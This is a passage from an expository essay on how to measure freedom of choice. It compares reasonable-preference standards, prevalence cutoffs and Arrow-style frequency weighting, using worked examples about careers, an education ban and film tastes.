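He argues that choosing how to die does not allow anyone to shape her life. Without the restriction to reasonable preferences, a slave choosing among hundreds of escape plans could also count as freer than a master choosing among fewer but far better options. But the restriction can exclude choices that seem worth having. If every child agrees that one toy is the best Christmas present, then a shop that has sold out of it offers no relevant options, however many other toys it stocks. Romero-Medina calls such a case pathological, arguing that reasonable preferences should vary more than that.

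When the best options are unavailable, his tie-breaker is to strike the top options from every reasonable ordering and count again. Once we strike life in prison, all three methods of execution become relevant, and the larger set wins by three to two. He describes the idea of freedom behind this second count as a compromise. With the tie-breaker, his verdict on the condemned prisoners matches the one Pattanaik and Xu reach by judging orderings from the start.

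A ranking of options can also be unreasonable even when each option is sensible to choose, as when someone would rather pay for an insurance policy than get the same policy for free. A standard that applied only to individual options would not rule out this preference.

Whether a preference is reasonable is also a separate question from whether the person reasoned well. Jill might rank engineering above teaching because her horoscope recommended it. Plenty of people have the same preference on good grounds, so the only thing wrong is her reason. In the opposite case, a careful woman pays for insurance because a leaflet has misled her into thinking that a free policy doesn't cover fire. She has reasoned well from what she read, but she still ranks a paid policy above an identical free one.

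The freedom rankings use orderings but not the reasons behind them, so two people with the same options and the same admissible orderings get the same result. A theorist who cares about reasons can account for them indirectly by admitting any ordering that somebody could hold for good reasons. Jill's ordering then stays admissible despite the horoscope, because another graduate could rank engineering first after comparing the two careers carefully.

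### Disagreement about what is reasonable

In *Freedom and Opportunity*, van Hees and Wissenburg (1999) argued that three ways of using preferences to value opportunities fail to solve important conceptual problems. These are taking a person's preferences as fixed, considering the preferences she might have in future, and considering the preferences of reasonable people. In *Autonomy-freedom and deliberation*, Costella credits them, along with Bavetta and Guala (2003), with the objection that it is hard to find a definition of reasonableness that people agree on.

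The objection matters because admitting or rejecting a single ordering, such as P3, can change a verdict. The theorist has to admit or reject every ordering, but the word "reasonable" doesn't mark a boundary between the two groups. For example, there are many occupations between casting bells and spending one's life sorting gravel by colour, each slightly odder than the one before.

Van Hees and Wissenburg also argued that the various measures of opportunity reflect different moral standards for judging how good the options are, not different conceptions of freedom. On this view, two theorists who disagree about P3 disagree about whether bell-casting was worth having, but they can agree completely about what Jill is free to do before and after the foundry closes. Van Hees and Wissenburg therefore proposed to discuss the meaning of freedom separately from the value of opportunity sets.

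A theorist who accepts this proposal can still use reasonable preferences, as long as she presents the result as a measure of how valuable someone's opportunities are. But she can no longer claim that the measure is neutral between moral views. When she excludes a preference ordering, she has to defend a judgement about what is worth wanting without appealing to the meaning of the word "freedom".

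Bavetta and Guala shifted the focus from a person's range of opportunities to her range of autonomous choices. Bavetta and Peragine (2006), in *Measuring autonomy freedom*, then proposed selecting the admissible preferences by what a person is aware of, and argued that this works better than selecting them by reasonableness. Their measure pairs each opportunity set with a list of potential orderings, so two people with the same options can get different scores. Awareness has the practical advantage that a researcher can ask someone which opportunities she knows about, whereas an interview could not establish that a preference is reasonable.

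A defender of reasonableness can reply that agreement about clear cases may be enough. To rank Sen's excellent set above the dreadful one, a theorist needs to reject only the 1,861 orderings in which every top-ranked option is dreadful. She can admit the other 2,822 without deciding whether bad is better than dismal, or whether great is better than terrific. But she can't rank {great} above {dismal} without rejecting more orderings, because those 2,822 include one that puts terrific first, dismal second and great last.

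Theorists who disagree about which preferences are reasonable can also look for rankings they share. Suppose one admits the orderings P1 and P2, and another admits P3 as well. Under the effective freedom ranking, for 12 of the 21 pairs of Jill's opportunity sets, they agree that the same set offers at least as much freedom as the other. Admitting an extra ordering can leave a pair unranked or turn a tie into a strict ranking, but it never reverses a strict ranking.

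Foster's count lacks this safeguard. If a theorist admits only P1, {engineering} has a count of 3 and {teaching, bell-casting} has a count of 2. If she admits all three orderings, the counts are 1 and 2, so the ranking reverses. Agreement on clear cases is therefore more useful to a theorist who leaves some pairs unranked than to one who fills the gaps by counting.

Even under the effective freedom ranking, the shared verdicts may not be the ones people need. Hardly anyone needs a formal measure to see that great, terrific and wonderful options are better than bad, awful and dismal ones. A measure would be more useful for the bell foundry, or for a restriction on an unpopular way of life. But theorists are likely to disagree about whether the preference for the lost option is reasonable in those cases, and if they do, they can report only that the answer depends on the standard.

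### Whether the standard solves the problem of adaptation

Some theorists turned to reasonable preferences because of cases like Bob's, in which Bob stops preferring medicine after a government bans medical education. According to Costella, theorists have considered adaptive preferences unreasonable, so a ranking based on reasonable preferences arguably avoids the problem. We can test this by changing which of Bob's two strict orderings the theorist counts.

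| Orderings the theorist admits | Does the ban reduce Bob's freedom? |
|---|---|
| Medicine above farming | Yes |
| Farming above medicine | No |
| Both | Yes |

The ban counts as a loss whenever the admissible set includes the ordering with medicine on top, whether or not it also includes Bob's adapted ordering, with farming on top. So the theorist solves the problem by keeping an ordering that Bob no longer holds, not by excluding adaptive preferences.

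In general, when someone removes options and adds nothing, excluding an ordering can hide a loss but can never reveal one. The smaller set can't be better than the larger one under any ordering, so the effective freedom ranking records a loss exactly when at least one admissible ordering puts a lost option above everything that remains. If a theorist weights the orderings, excluding the one with farming on top increases the measured loss, which was already above zero, because the other ordering then carries all the weight.

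The exclusion would also be hard to justify. Many people have always preferred farming to medicine, and that preference isn't unreasonable. If something is wrong with Bob's preference, it is how he came to have it. The philosopher David Enoch suggests that adaptive preferences may be "preferences formed for reasons of the wrong kind". On this view, the closure of the medical schools might give Bob a good reason to stop longing for a medical career, but it doesn't show that medicine is a worse career than farming.

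Enoch puts more emphasis on autonomy. He argues that an adaptive preference caused by injustice is less autonomous, which affects both its contribution to the person's well-being and the reasons against interfering with her. Neither diagnosis implies that the ordering itself is faulty. A theorist who removes the ordering from the admissible set because of Bob's case also removes it for a man who prefers farming because he spent a happy summer on a farm.

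Excluding the adapted ordering would sometimes change the verdict. Suppose the government bans medical education but offers Bob a subsidised farm, which is better than the ordinary farm he could have had before. If he ranks medicine first, the subsidised farm second and the ordinary farm third, the best option in his old set scores 3 and the best in his new set scores 2. If he ranks the subsidised farm first and medicine second, the scores are 2 and 3. If both orderings are admissible, the two sets are not comparable. A theorist who excluded the second ordering could conclude that Bob is worse off, but many sensible people would prefer a subsidised farm to a medical career even if the medical schools were open.

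A standard of reasonableness therefore helps with Bob's case only if it keeps the ordering that ranks medicine first. An objective standard probably will, because it makes sense to want to be a doctor. A person-relative standard may not, because Pattanaik and Xu's reasonable person is in "the agent's situation", and Bob's situation now includes the ban. If the ban has lasted twenty years and he has spent them building up a herd and raising children on the farm, a reasonable person in his situation might well have stopped wanting to practise medicine.

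To keep medicine at the top of the ordering, the theorist could imagine a reasonable person in the situation Bob would have been in without the ban. But she would then have to decide how much else to change. Without the ban, Bob might have gone to medical school, moved to a city and never learned to love farming. Or he might have failed his first exams and come home to the farm anyway.

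## Preferences found in a population, and where to put the cutoff

A theorist who counts the preferences people actually have can ask the people of some country to rank careers. If enough of them put medicine above farming, that ordering is admissible for Bob, even if he stopped wanting to be a doctor years ago. She doesn't need to imagine Bob's life without the ban, or to decide whether it makes sense to want to practise medicine or cast bells.

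### Where the proposal comes from

Costella lists "the preferences that a relevant percentage of people in society holds" among the accounts of what makes a preference reasonable, but she names nobody who defends this one. For a complete overview, she refers readers to Dowding and van Hees's (2009) survey in *The Handbook of Rational and Social Choice*. Several of the writers she names as supporters of reasonable preferences come close to this account.

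Jones and Sugden start from facts about people in general. In their procedure, as Cote (2021) describes it in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, the theorist sets aside what she knows about the particular person's preferences. She uses general knowledge of human desires to ask what someone in the same situation might prefer, and repeats this until she has a list of preference orderings. One ordering on the list is enough for an option to count, however rare that ordering is. The preference must also be intelligible, which in Cote's account rules out generally wanting to avoid pain on Tuesdays more than pain on Wednesdays.

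Romero-Medina's 1998 working paper refers to the orderings of "a reasonable person in a society", but sets no minimum share of people who must hold an ordering for it to count. The abstract of his 2001 article mentions only orderings "that a reasonable person may have". Sugden's proposal to measure the opportunity to satisfy "preferences in general" could cover either the preferences of real people or a wider class. The subtitle of his later paper, *Opportunity as a space for individuality* (2003), refers to "the impossibility of measuring" opportunity.

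The simplest population test admits an ordering if anybody holds it. Among eight billion people, somebody probably holds almost any ordering of three careers, and P1, P2 and P3 are enough to reduce Foster's ranking to set inclusion. A theorist who wants more verdicts than set inclusion gives needs a prevalence cutoff, the minimum share of a population that must hold an ordering before she admits it.

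### What a count has in its favour

Two theorists who disagree about how many people hold P3 can run a survey, which could never settle whether P3 is reasonable.

A count also suits Sugden's purpose, which was to find a unit of account for people's interests in contractarian theories. These theories justify social rules by showing that the rules are likely to serve everyone's interests, so that everyone could agree to them. People who disagree about what is worth wanting might still accept a count of the preferences people actually have.

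The result is less clearly neutral, because the measure favours common tastes over rare ones even though the theorist passes no judgement on bell-casting. Garnett (2016), in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, argues that a liberal commitment to neutrality is best served by keeping a plain count of options as one component of the ranking. That count would fall when the bell foundry closed, even if nobody wanted to work there.

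A population test also counts common preferences that make little sense. If most people in a town distrust anything free, then offering someone a paid insurance policy identical to the free one she already has increases her measured freedom.

Preferences are also harder to observe than choices. Romero-Medina gives the example of a business trip from Europe to America in a fifteenth-century ship. That option is barely relevant while there are aeroplanes, but it would become relevant if the world ran out of oil. A passenger list from 1500 shows that people chose the ship, but they couldn't have flown, so it isn't evidence that they preferred ships to aeroplanes. The theorist has to ask people how they rank options they don't have, and Sugden himself stresses that people often lack stable or consistent preferences.

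### Which people to count

Suppose Jill's home town has 1,000 people. Of these, 600 hold P1 (engineering, then teaching, then bell-casting), 360 hold P2 (teaching, then engineering, then bell-casting), and 40 hold P3 (bell-casting, then engineering, then teaching). P3 just meets a 4% cutoff in the town. If the country has 10 million people and 20,000 of them hold P3, the national share is 0.2%, and P3 falls well below the cutoff. Jill belongs to both populations, and the figures don't show which one should determine her freedom.

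Counting all of humanity avoids favouring one country, but it makes a percentage cutoff look strange. If 0.2% of eight billion people hold P3, the theorist leaves out a preference held by 16 million people, although she admitted it in the town, where 40 people held it. A cutoff of 40 people rather than 4% would have the opposite problem, admitting almost every preference in a large country and none in a village of thirty.

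The theorist could instead look for people who resemble Jill, such as recent graduates with her qualifications. But the theorist has to decide which similarities matter, and each one she requires shrinks the group. If she continues until the group contains only Jill, she is back to counting one person's present preference, and Bob's ban again takes nothing away from him.

Past generations can supply preferences that have since died out, but are little help with newer options. A farmer in 1700, for example, had no view on whether software engineering was better than teaching.

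### When a stranger changes his mind

One of the town's 40 holders of P3, a retired bell-founder whom Jill has never met, decides one evening that he would rather have been an engineer. The share of people who hold P3 falls to 3.9%, which is below the cutoff. Closing the foundry that morning would have reduced Jill's freedom, but closing it the next morning would not, although her own options and preferences are the same in both cases.

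If the old man's preference is merely evidence of what people can want, as a defender might say, then there is no reason to drop P3 when he changes his mind. His having held it for forty years is still good evidence that a person can hold it. The theorist should then pool evidence from as many places and periods as she can, and use a cutoff only to screen out errors, such as people ticking the wrong box.

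If a preference counts because of the share of people who hold it, the defender has to explain why that share should matter to Jill. One possible explanation is that the measure describes the town's residents as a group rather than Jill in particular. A town council deciding which workplaces to support doesn't know who will want to use them, so it may reasonably consider the mix of tastes among residents. This is a good defence of a measure of the town's opportunities, but it doesn't show that one resident's freedom depends on her neighbours' tastes.

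The measure can also ignore Jill's own preference. Suppose she is one of the 39 who still want to cast bells. The foundry's closing takes away her favourite career, and the theorist records no loss because too few people share her taste.

The obvious repair, always admitting a person's own present ordering, makes the closing count as a loss for the 39 and for nobody else, but only until they adapt. If Jill later comes to prefer engineering, P3 is no longer hers and still isn't common enough to count. A bell-caster's loss therefore stops counting once they adapt, while Bob's would still count because plenty of other people want to be doctors.

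### Tastes that do not exist yet

Suppose someone invents a musical instrument, and a government bans it before anyone else has heard it. Nobody yet prefers playing it to playing the piano, so the ban counts as harmless under any test based on how common a preference is. While the ban lasts, hardly anyone can acquire the taste, so the next survey will give the same result.

Jones and Sugden's procedure handles this case better. People generally enjoy making music, and many take up unfamiliar instruments, so a theorist can infer that somebody might prefer the new one. She could also forecast how many people would play it if it were on sale, and apply her cutoff to the forecast. Forecasting is sensible, but it gives up some of the advantage of counting preferences that people already have.

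The omission matters more if, as Cote argues, freedom is valuable partly because it lets people improve their preferences through learning. An option that nobody wants yet may be worth having because people would find out whether they want it by trying it.

### Tastes formed under oppression

When a whole population adapts its preferences, surveying it repeats Bob's problem. Suppose that 30% of the women in a country rank medicine above every other career when a new government bars women from practising it. With a 4% cutoff, the law counts as reducing every woman's freedom. Sixty years later the law is unchanged, but girls have grown up without seeing a woman doctor, and only 3% of women now put medicine first. By the same measure, the law no longer reduces any woman's freedom, and repealing it would not make women freer.

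A theorist could use another population, such as women in a neighbouring country or women before the law was passed. But if she picks it because its tastes are free from oppression, she needs a way to tell which tastes oppression has distorted. She can't learn this from surveys of preferences, because the share could also be 3% in a country where women may practise medicine but prefer other work.

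She can avoid some of this difficulty by counting an ordering if it passes the cutoff in any one of several populations. Including the women of sixty years ago then puts medicine back on the list, so she doesn't have to decide which group's tastes are sound. This may also bring in preferences that oppression produced elsewhere, but, as in Bob's case, adding an ordering can't hide the loss when a law only removes options. Including many populations is therefore fairly safe for detecting restrictions, though it is less useful when a government takes away one thing and offers another in return.

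Romero-Medina's basic rule can also miss a loss when everyone's tastes agree, as with the sold-out toy. In another of his examples, a country has no free press, and everyone agrees that only free newspapers are worth choosing. Under the rule, cutting the papers on sale from five to one makes no difference. This would happen whether the theorist got the orderings from a survey or her own judgement, because the rule compares every paper with one that nobody can buy.

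### What happens at 4%

The town of 1,000 shows how much the position of the cutoff matters. In the table, all three careers are open at first, and then either the bell foundry or the teaching colleges close.

| Cutoff | Orderings admitted | Is closing the foundry a loss? | Is closing the colleges a loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% or lower | P1, P2, P3 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 4%, up to 36% | P1, P2 | No | Yes |
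| Above 36%, up to 60% | P1 | No | No |
| Above 60% | None | No | No |

In the extreme case in the last row, no orderings are admissible. Every set then trivially does at least as well as every other, so a choice of all three careers ranks level with bell-casting alone. A cutoff above 50% can admit at most one ordering, and in a divided population it may admit none.

With the cutoff at exactly 4%, one person moving can change the result. If one holder of P3 emigrates, the share falls to 39/999, or about 3.90%, and bell-casting adds nothing to a set that contains either of the other careers. A newcomer to the original town who holds P1 has the same effect, since 40/1001 is also just below 4%, even though nobody who wants to cast bells has moved or changed their mind. After the emigrant leaves, P3 could qualify again if 24 people who don't hold it left too, because 39/975 is exactly 4%.

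A theorist who surveys only part of the town may not know whether a preference meets the cutoff. In a random sample of 200 from the original 1,000, at least eight people must hold P3 for it to reach 4%. More than four in ten such samples will include fewer than eight.

The size of the jump is as awkward as its position. P3 has no force below the cutoff, but when it is admissible it has as much force as P1, which has fifteen times as many holders. The 40 people who put bell-casting first can then prevent the theorist from ranking {engineering} above {bell-casting}, although the other 960 all prefer engineering.

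A longer list of careers also makes each ordering rarer. Suppose the theorist adds farming, and the 40 people who hold P3 divide evenly over where to place it. It can go in four places, so P3 splits into four orderings with ten holders each. Each ordering is now held by 1% of the town and fails the cutoff, although the same 40 people may still prefer bell-casting to engineering or teaching. Ten careers have 3,628,800 possible orderings without ties. A town of 1,000 might then contain no two people with the same ordering, and a 4% cutoff would exclude everyone.

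She can avoid this by applying the cutoff to losses instead of whole orderings. Losing an option then counts as a loss if at least 4% of people preferred that option to everything that remains. The foundry's closing is therefore a loss in the original town, no matter how the 40 people rank the other careers.

But a larger town might have ten unusual trades, each the favourite of a different 3% of the population, with engineering as everyone's second choice. If the government closes all ten at once, 30% of people lose their favourite trade, and the loss counts. If it closes one trade a year, only 3% lose their favourite each time, and no closing counts. After ten years the options are the same as if all ten trades had closed together. The theorist records no loss in any of the ten years, but she would have recorded one if she had compared the first year with the last.

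### Cutoffs on reasonableness

Judging preferences by reasonableness instead of prevalence doesn't remove the jump. Suppose a theorist scores orderings for reasonableness from 0 to 1, gives P1 0.9, P2 0.8 and P3 0.5, and admits any that score at least 0.5. If she then reads a pessimistic article about the bell trade and lowers P3 to 0.49, bell-casting again adds nothing to a set that contains engineering or teaching. Any rule that fully admits or fully excludes preferences based on a matter of degree will have a jump like this at its cutoff.

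Intelligibility, the standard in Cote's account of Jones and Sugden, also comes in degrees. A student who would rather be in pain on Wednesday because she has an exam on Tuesday is easy to understand. Someone who thinks Tuesday is unlucky is harder to understand, and someone who minds Tuesday's pain more for no reason is baffling.

Emigration can make P3 less common but not less reasonable, so under a reasonableness cutoff Jill's freedom no longer depends on who lives in her town. It depends instead on the theorist's opinions, and a small change in those is harder to notice because nobody can measure reasonableness precisely.

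Cote applies the threshold to options instead of preference orderings. He asks whether an option is good enough that people can always hold someone responsible for what she did if she could have chosen that option instead. A person who tells a white lie has an excuse if her only alternative was a broken arm, but she has no excuse for anything if her alternative was a pleasant, fully paid holiday in New Zealand. An option qualifies if, by common standards, it is not horribly worse than the alternatives. Cote thinks that people widely share the judgements behind these practices of holding people responsible and excusing them, so his test still depends on the population, but on its shared standards instead of a count of its preferences.

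His simplest rule compares sets by how many qualifying options they contain, treating a set with none as if it had one, and breaks ties by the total number of options. Suppose that one person can choose between engineering and bell-casting, which both qualify, and another can choose between engineering and ten dreadful jobs that don't. Under this rule, the first person has more freedom, by two qualifying options to one. If news about toxic fumes then makes bell-casting just bad enough to fail the test, each person has one qualifying option, and the second person has more freedom because the tie is broken by total options, eleven to two.

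Cote also develops a more continuous rule that accounts for degrees of quality. He concludes that these rules measure how valuable freedom is in itself, since he thinks the quality of a person's options doesn't affect how much freedom she has.

### Can a theorist live with a cutoff?

People can use vague words successfully because most cases are clear. For example, nobody knows exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but this rarely causes trouble. Cote makes the related point that his own test requires only coarse judgements, so it leaves less room for disagreement.

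Like the earlier appeal to clear cases, this doesn't help much with the bell foundry, because P3 is a borderline preference. It also fits reasonableness better than prevalence. A 4% cutoff is precise, but there is no reason to choose it over 3%.

The law has many cutoffs like this, such as a voting age of eighteen, and people accept them because officials need a simple public rule. A council could adopt a 4% rule for the same reason. But officials can set a voting age without claiming that people become wise at eighteen, whereas ranking Jill's freedom means making a claim about whether she had more of it before the foundry closed than after.

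A more cautious theorist could accept only verdicts that hold under every defensible cutoff. Suppose she regards anything from 1% to 10% as defensible. In the original town, cutoffs up to 4% admit all three orderings and the rest admit only P1 and P2. This leaves her with the 12 pairs of sets on which those two lists agree. In nine of those pairs, one set offers strictly more freedom under every cutoff. The other three pairs compare {engineering}, {teaching} and {engineering, teaching} with the same sets plus bell-casting. Bell-casting adds freedom under some of the cutoffs but not others, so the theorist has no verdict on whether closing the foundry is a loss.

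This method spares the theorist from choosing a single cutoff, but she still has to decide which cutoff is the lowest defensible one. Lowering the cutoff adds orderings, which can remove rankings but never add them, so the 12 ranked pairs are those that are ranked at the lowest defensible cutoff. If she had set that cutoff at 4%, one person's emigration would have raised the number of ranked pairs from 12 to 17.

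Romero-Medina has a comparable rule, a stricter form of his tie-breaker. The tie-breaker removes the best options from every ordering and counts again. Under the stricter form, one set ranks at least as high as another only if it does at least as well in every round. In his example, with five orderings of six options, the sets tie in the first count, the larger set wins the next two rounds, the sets tie in two more, and the smaller set wins the last. The ordinary tie-breaker ranks the larger set higher because it wins the first round that isn't a tie, while the stricter form leaves the two unranked. He suggests that the stricter form may suit fundamental rights such as a free press, where a ranking should have to meet a higher standard.

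That suggests another reply, which is to let the purpose of the measure set the cutoff. A college that can afford a course only if 40 people enrol has a reason to treat 40 and 39 differently. A court asking whether a law has restricted a minority's way of life should count much rarer preferences, since a small group may be the one that needs its protection. Cote reports a similar concern in Rawls and Scanlon, who want political philosophy to allow for any aims compatible with a general desire for what everyone has reason to value. A narrower list could allow real restrictions on people's freedom.

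We can usually tell from a cutoff's purpose whether it should be high or low, but seldom exactly what number it should be. The college bases its figure on its budget and uses it to decide which courses are worth running. That figure doesn't show who loses freedom when a course closes. Cutoffs chosen for different purposes will also give different answers about Jill, so an official who reports one of those answers needs to say which cutoff she used. Otherwise she could choose whichever cutoff makes the foundry's closing look harmless.

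The remaining reply is to drop the cutoff and weight each ordering by its share of the population. Then, when the bell-caster emigrates, the weight of P3 falls from 4% to about 3.9%, and the measured loss from closing the foundry shrinks slightly instead of vanishing.

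## Weighting preferences by how common they are

A theorist who weights preferences by how common they are doesn't have to decide whether 40 bell-casters in a town of 1,000 are enough to count. She includes their preference ordering and gives it a weight of 4%. Economists developed this kind of weighting to describe one person who is unsure of her future tastes, so applying it to a population needs a separate defence.

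### Arrow's measure and its roots in Kreps

In 1979, Kreps studied a person who has to pick a set of options today and one option from that set later, without knowing today what she will want then. Someone who books a restaurant for next week, for example, may prefer a longer menu because she doesn't yet know what she will want to eat.

Kreps proved that we can reproduce a complete and transitive ranking of sets of options from a list of possible future tastes exactly when the ranking meets two conditions. Adding options must never make a set worse. And if adding some options to a set makes no difference, adding the same options to any larger set that contains it must make no difference either. To reproduce the ranking, we find the utility of each set's best option under each taste and add up the results.

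Kenneth Arrow used the same construction to measure freedom in *A Note on Freedom and Flexibility* (1995). Foster quotes him as holding that freedom "must be grounded in a multiplicity of preferences". But Arrow also thought that the concept has no practical meaning unless it ranks every pair of sets. He therefore gave each possible preference a utility function and a probability. If *u*₁(A) is the utility of the best option in A under the first preference, and *p*₁ is the probability of that preference, the value of A is:

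U(A) = *p*₁*u*₁(A) + *p*₂*u*₂(A) + … + *p*ₘ*u*ₘ(A)

Economists call this sum expected indirect utility. Nehring's *Preference for Flexibility and Freedom of Choice in a Savage Framework* gives axioms under which a person ranks sets this way, and relates them to freedom of choice. Because each set has a single number, any two sets can be compared and the ranking has no cycles. If every probability is above zero, it also agrees with the effective freedom ranking on every pair of sets that the effective freedom ranking can compare. In the abstract of *Freedom and Social Choice* (2006), Arrow says he "mildly" supports his earlier view of freedom as flexibility.

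### Kamala's films

Foster illustrates the measure with Kamala, whose taste in films switches between dancing and fighting. On a dance night, a film's utility to her is its number of dance scenes minus its number of fight scenes, and on a fight night it is the reverse. Film *w* has a utility of 5 on dance nights and −5 on fight nights. Film *z* has −3 on dance nights and 3 on fight nights, and film *y* has 0 on both.

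If the two moods are equally likely, {*w*}, {*y*} and {*z*} are each worth 0, because the good nights cancel out the bad ones. The pair {*w*, *z*} is worth 4, since Kamala gets 5 on dance nights and 3 on fight nights. Adding *y* to this pair doesn't change its value, because she would never choose it.

The effective freedom ranking doesn't rank the three single films against each other, whereas Arrow's measure ranks them equally. Adding the same film to two tied sets can break the tie. If we add *y* to {*w*}, the value rises to 2.5, but if we add *y* to {*z*}, it rises only to 1.5. An average of 0 doesn't show which mood a film suits, which we need to know to predict how useful the film will be alongside others.

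### From one person's moods to a population's tastes

Both of these tastes belong to Kamala, and the probabilities describe how often she is in each mood. Frequency weighting keeps Arrow's formula but replaces the probabilities with population shares. The two tastes then belong to different people, some who always love dancing and others who always love fights.

Foster doesn't weight preferences by how common they are. Sher (2015) leaves room for doing so in *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom*, because he says that a ranking based on flexibility requires knowledge about the preferences of "an individual or a population of individuals".

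Suppose a share *q* of a town loves fights and everyone else loves dancing. If the cinema shows only *w*, the value is 5(1 − *q*) − 5*q*, or 5 − 10*q*. If it also shows *z*, the fight-lovers get 3 instead of −5, and the value is 5 − 2*q*. Adding *z* raises the value by 8*q*.

| Share who love fights | {*w*} | {*z*} | {*w*, *z*} | Gain from adding *z* to {*w*} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
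| 10% | 4 | −2.4 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| 1% | 4.9 | −2.94 | 4.98 | 0.08 |

Ravi lives in the town where 10% love fights, and he is one of them. By his own utilities, *w* is worth −5 and *z* is worth 3. Frequency weighting gives {*w*} a value of 4 and {*z*} a value of −2.4, no matter who has the options. By this measure, Ravi is better placed at a cinema that shows only *w*, which he can't stand, than at one that shows only *z*, which he likes. Nobody in the town gets 4 from {*w*}, since nine people in ten get 5 and the rest get −5.

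### No cutoff, but rare tastes fade

Weighting removes the jumps that a cutoff causes. If we treat the scores for Jill's three careers as utilities, closing the bell foundry lowers the value of her options from 3 to 2.96, because the 4% who hold P3 drop from 3 to 2. Closing the teaching colleges instead would lower it by 0.36, nine times as much, because nine times as many people rank teaching first.

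Splitting the bell-casters' ordering into four no longer removes them from the measure, since four weights of 1% add up to 4%. Closing ten unusual trades one at a time also reduces the measure by as much in total as closing them all at once.

But a rare taste can have so little weight that it almost never affects a decision. Suppose that 1% of the town loves fights, which is ten people in an audience of 1,000. The cinema drops *z*, the only film they like, to pay for slightly more comfortable seats. Each fight-lover loses 8 units of utility, while each of the 990 dance-lovers goes from 5 to 5.1. The measure rises from 4.98 to 4.999, so the change counts as an improvement.

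A utilitarian might accept this result as a judgement about total welfare, but it is harder to accept as a judgement about freedom, particularly when the options are ways of life rather than films. A cutoff at least lets a minority just above the line block a ranking that goes against it. Frequency weighting always gives a small minority some influence, but enough small benefits to other people can outweigh anything that minority loses.

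Oppression can also reduce a preference's weight. When a long ban cuts the share of women who rank medicine first from 30% to 3%, the measured loss falls by 90%, though not to zero as it did with a 4% cutoff.

### How strongly people want things

The effective freedom ranking depends only on the order in which people rank the options, while Arrow's measure also depends on the size of their utilities. If we double the fight-lovers' utilities, *w* is worth −10 to them and *z* is worth 6. They still rank the films in the same order, but adding *z* to {*w*} raises Arrow's measure by 16*q* instead of 8*q*. In the town where 10% love fights, the gain goes from 0.8 to 1.6.

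Doubling the fight lovers' utilities can also change which set ranks higher. When half the town loves fights, {*w*} and {*z*} tie at 0 on the original scale. After the doubling, {*w*} is worth −2.5 and {*z*} is worth 1.5. When only 10% love fights, we have to multiply their utilities by nine to produce a tie, and by more than nine to rank {*z*} higher.

In each case, the fight-lovers' influence on the ranking depends on their share multiplied by the scale of their utilities. If 10% of a town love fights and their utilities are nine times as large, the town ranks every set of films exactly as the evenly divided town does on the original scale. Kreps's theorem has the same feature, since his sum contains no separate probabilities. Sher notes in *Neutral freedom and freedom as control* that different probabilities can represent the same ranking unless we first restrict the utility functions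 to a common scale.

This makes population shares less objective than they appear. A survey can show that 10% of people love fights, but the theorist can't use that figure until she decides how to compare one person's utilities with another's. Foster makes the practical point that Arrow's method requires people to agree on both the utilities and the probabilities.

One common scale sets each person's worst option at 0 and best at 1. That treats someone who mildly prefers fights like someone who cares about little else. It also makes the results depend on which options the theorist lists. Suppose bell-casting is worth 10 to a bell-caster, engineering 5 and teaching 0. On this scale, these become 1, 0.5 and 0, so he loses 0.5 when the foundry closes and he becomes an engineer. If the theorist adds sorting gravel, a job the bell-caster would never take and values at −90, bell-casting stays at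 1 but engineering rises to 0.95, so his loss shrinks to 0.05.

Treating all options alike doesn't remove the difficulty. In *Neutral freedom and freedom as control*, Sher imagines judges who value flexibility but are neutral between the options until they learn their preferences, so swapping two options throughout a set never changes its value to them. He gives an example with three options and two neutral judges who disagree. The first judge will turn out to like exactly one option, which is worth 1 to her, while the others are worth 0. The second will dislike exactly one, which is worth 0 to her, while the others are worth 1. Each option is equally likely to be the one the first judge likes, and equally likely to be the one the second dislikes.

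We can reproduce Sher's figures with two choice situations:

- A judge can have either of two of the options for certain. This is worth 2/3 to the first judge, because there is one chance in three that the option she likes is missing. It is worth 1 to the second judge, who can always avoid the one she dislikes.
- A judge can ask for any of the three options. She gets what she asked for with probability 7/9, and each of the others with probability 1/9. This is worth 7/9 to the first judge and 8/9 to the second.

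The first judge therefore prefers the second situation, and the second judge prefers the first. They agree about how likely each option is to be the odd one out, and disagree only because their utilities follow different patterns.

### Shares as evidence about one person

The main defence of using population shares is that they are the best evidence available about a stranger. If a theorist knows only that someone lives in a town where 10% of people love fights, the chance that this person loves fights is 10%. Treating the person as equally likely to love fights or not would ignore that evidence.

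Weighting preferences by how common they are is a sound way to guess what someone wants, but the theorist has to say what the person's options are worth. Suppose the stranger is Ravi. Before he says anything, adding *z* to {*w*} is worth 0.8 to him by this method. When he mentions that he loves fights, the probability that he has that taste rises to 1 and the gain becomes 8. If he had said that he loved dancing, the gain would have become 0. The gain changes only because the theorist has learned more about Ravi, while Ravi and the cinema have stayed the same.

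A defender can reply that 0.8 was only an estimate, which should change when better evidence arrives. But then it was an estimate of how well the films serve Ravi's actual taste, and the defender is back to valuing options by a person's present preference. Likewise, Bob's loss from the ban was estimated at 0.1 because one person in ten would rather be a doctor, and it falls to 0 once he says that he prefers farming.

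The defender could keep Bob's loss at 0.1 whatever he reports. Her measure would still count the ban against him, but she could no longer defend the weight as evidence about Bob. She would need another reason to think that his loss depends on how many of his neighbours want to be doctors.

She might say that the weight allows for the chance that Bob will change his mind again. This is close to Arrow's own model, but population shares are the wrong evidence for it. A survey on any given night could find that about 10% of residents want fights in each of two very different towns. In the first, a tenth of the residents always love fights and the rest always love dancing. In the second, everybody is like Kamala and wants fights on one night in ten, with the moods falling on different nights for different people. Showing *z* as well as *w* is worth 8 a night to the tenth who love fights in the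 first town and nothing to everyone else there, while in the second it is worth an average of 0.8 a night to each resident. To tell the towns apart, we would have to follow the same people over time. For Bob, we would need to know how often people who have given up on medicine come back to it.

Other people's tastes can also affect someone's freedom by determining which options are available when she wants them. In Sher's example, a community shares a bicycle. If there is a 1/3 chance that someone else is using it, a person who wants to ride to the lake can do so with probability 2/3 and otherwise has to stay at home. Sharing things gives each person very little freedom if everyone wants them at the same time, but it is almost as good as each person having her own if their wants rarely coincide.

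This is a good reason to study a population's preferences, but it doesn't support frequency weighting. Demand for the bicycle changes what a person can do, whereas frequency weights change only how much her options count. The two effects can also be opposite. Someone with a rare taste may find that what she wants is always available because so few other people want it, yet frequency weights would make that option count for less.

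### Comparisons that hold for a range of weights

A theorist who doubts her weights can check whether a comparison holds under different ones. Foster shows that set A ranks at least as high as set B under every possible weighting exactly when A offers at least as much effective freedom as B. If A does at least as well under every preference, B cannot have a higher weighted average, but if B does better under even one preference, putting all the weight on that preference ranks B higher.

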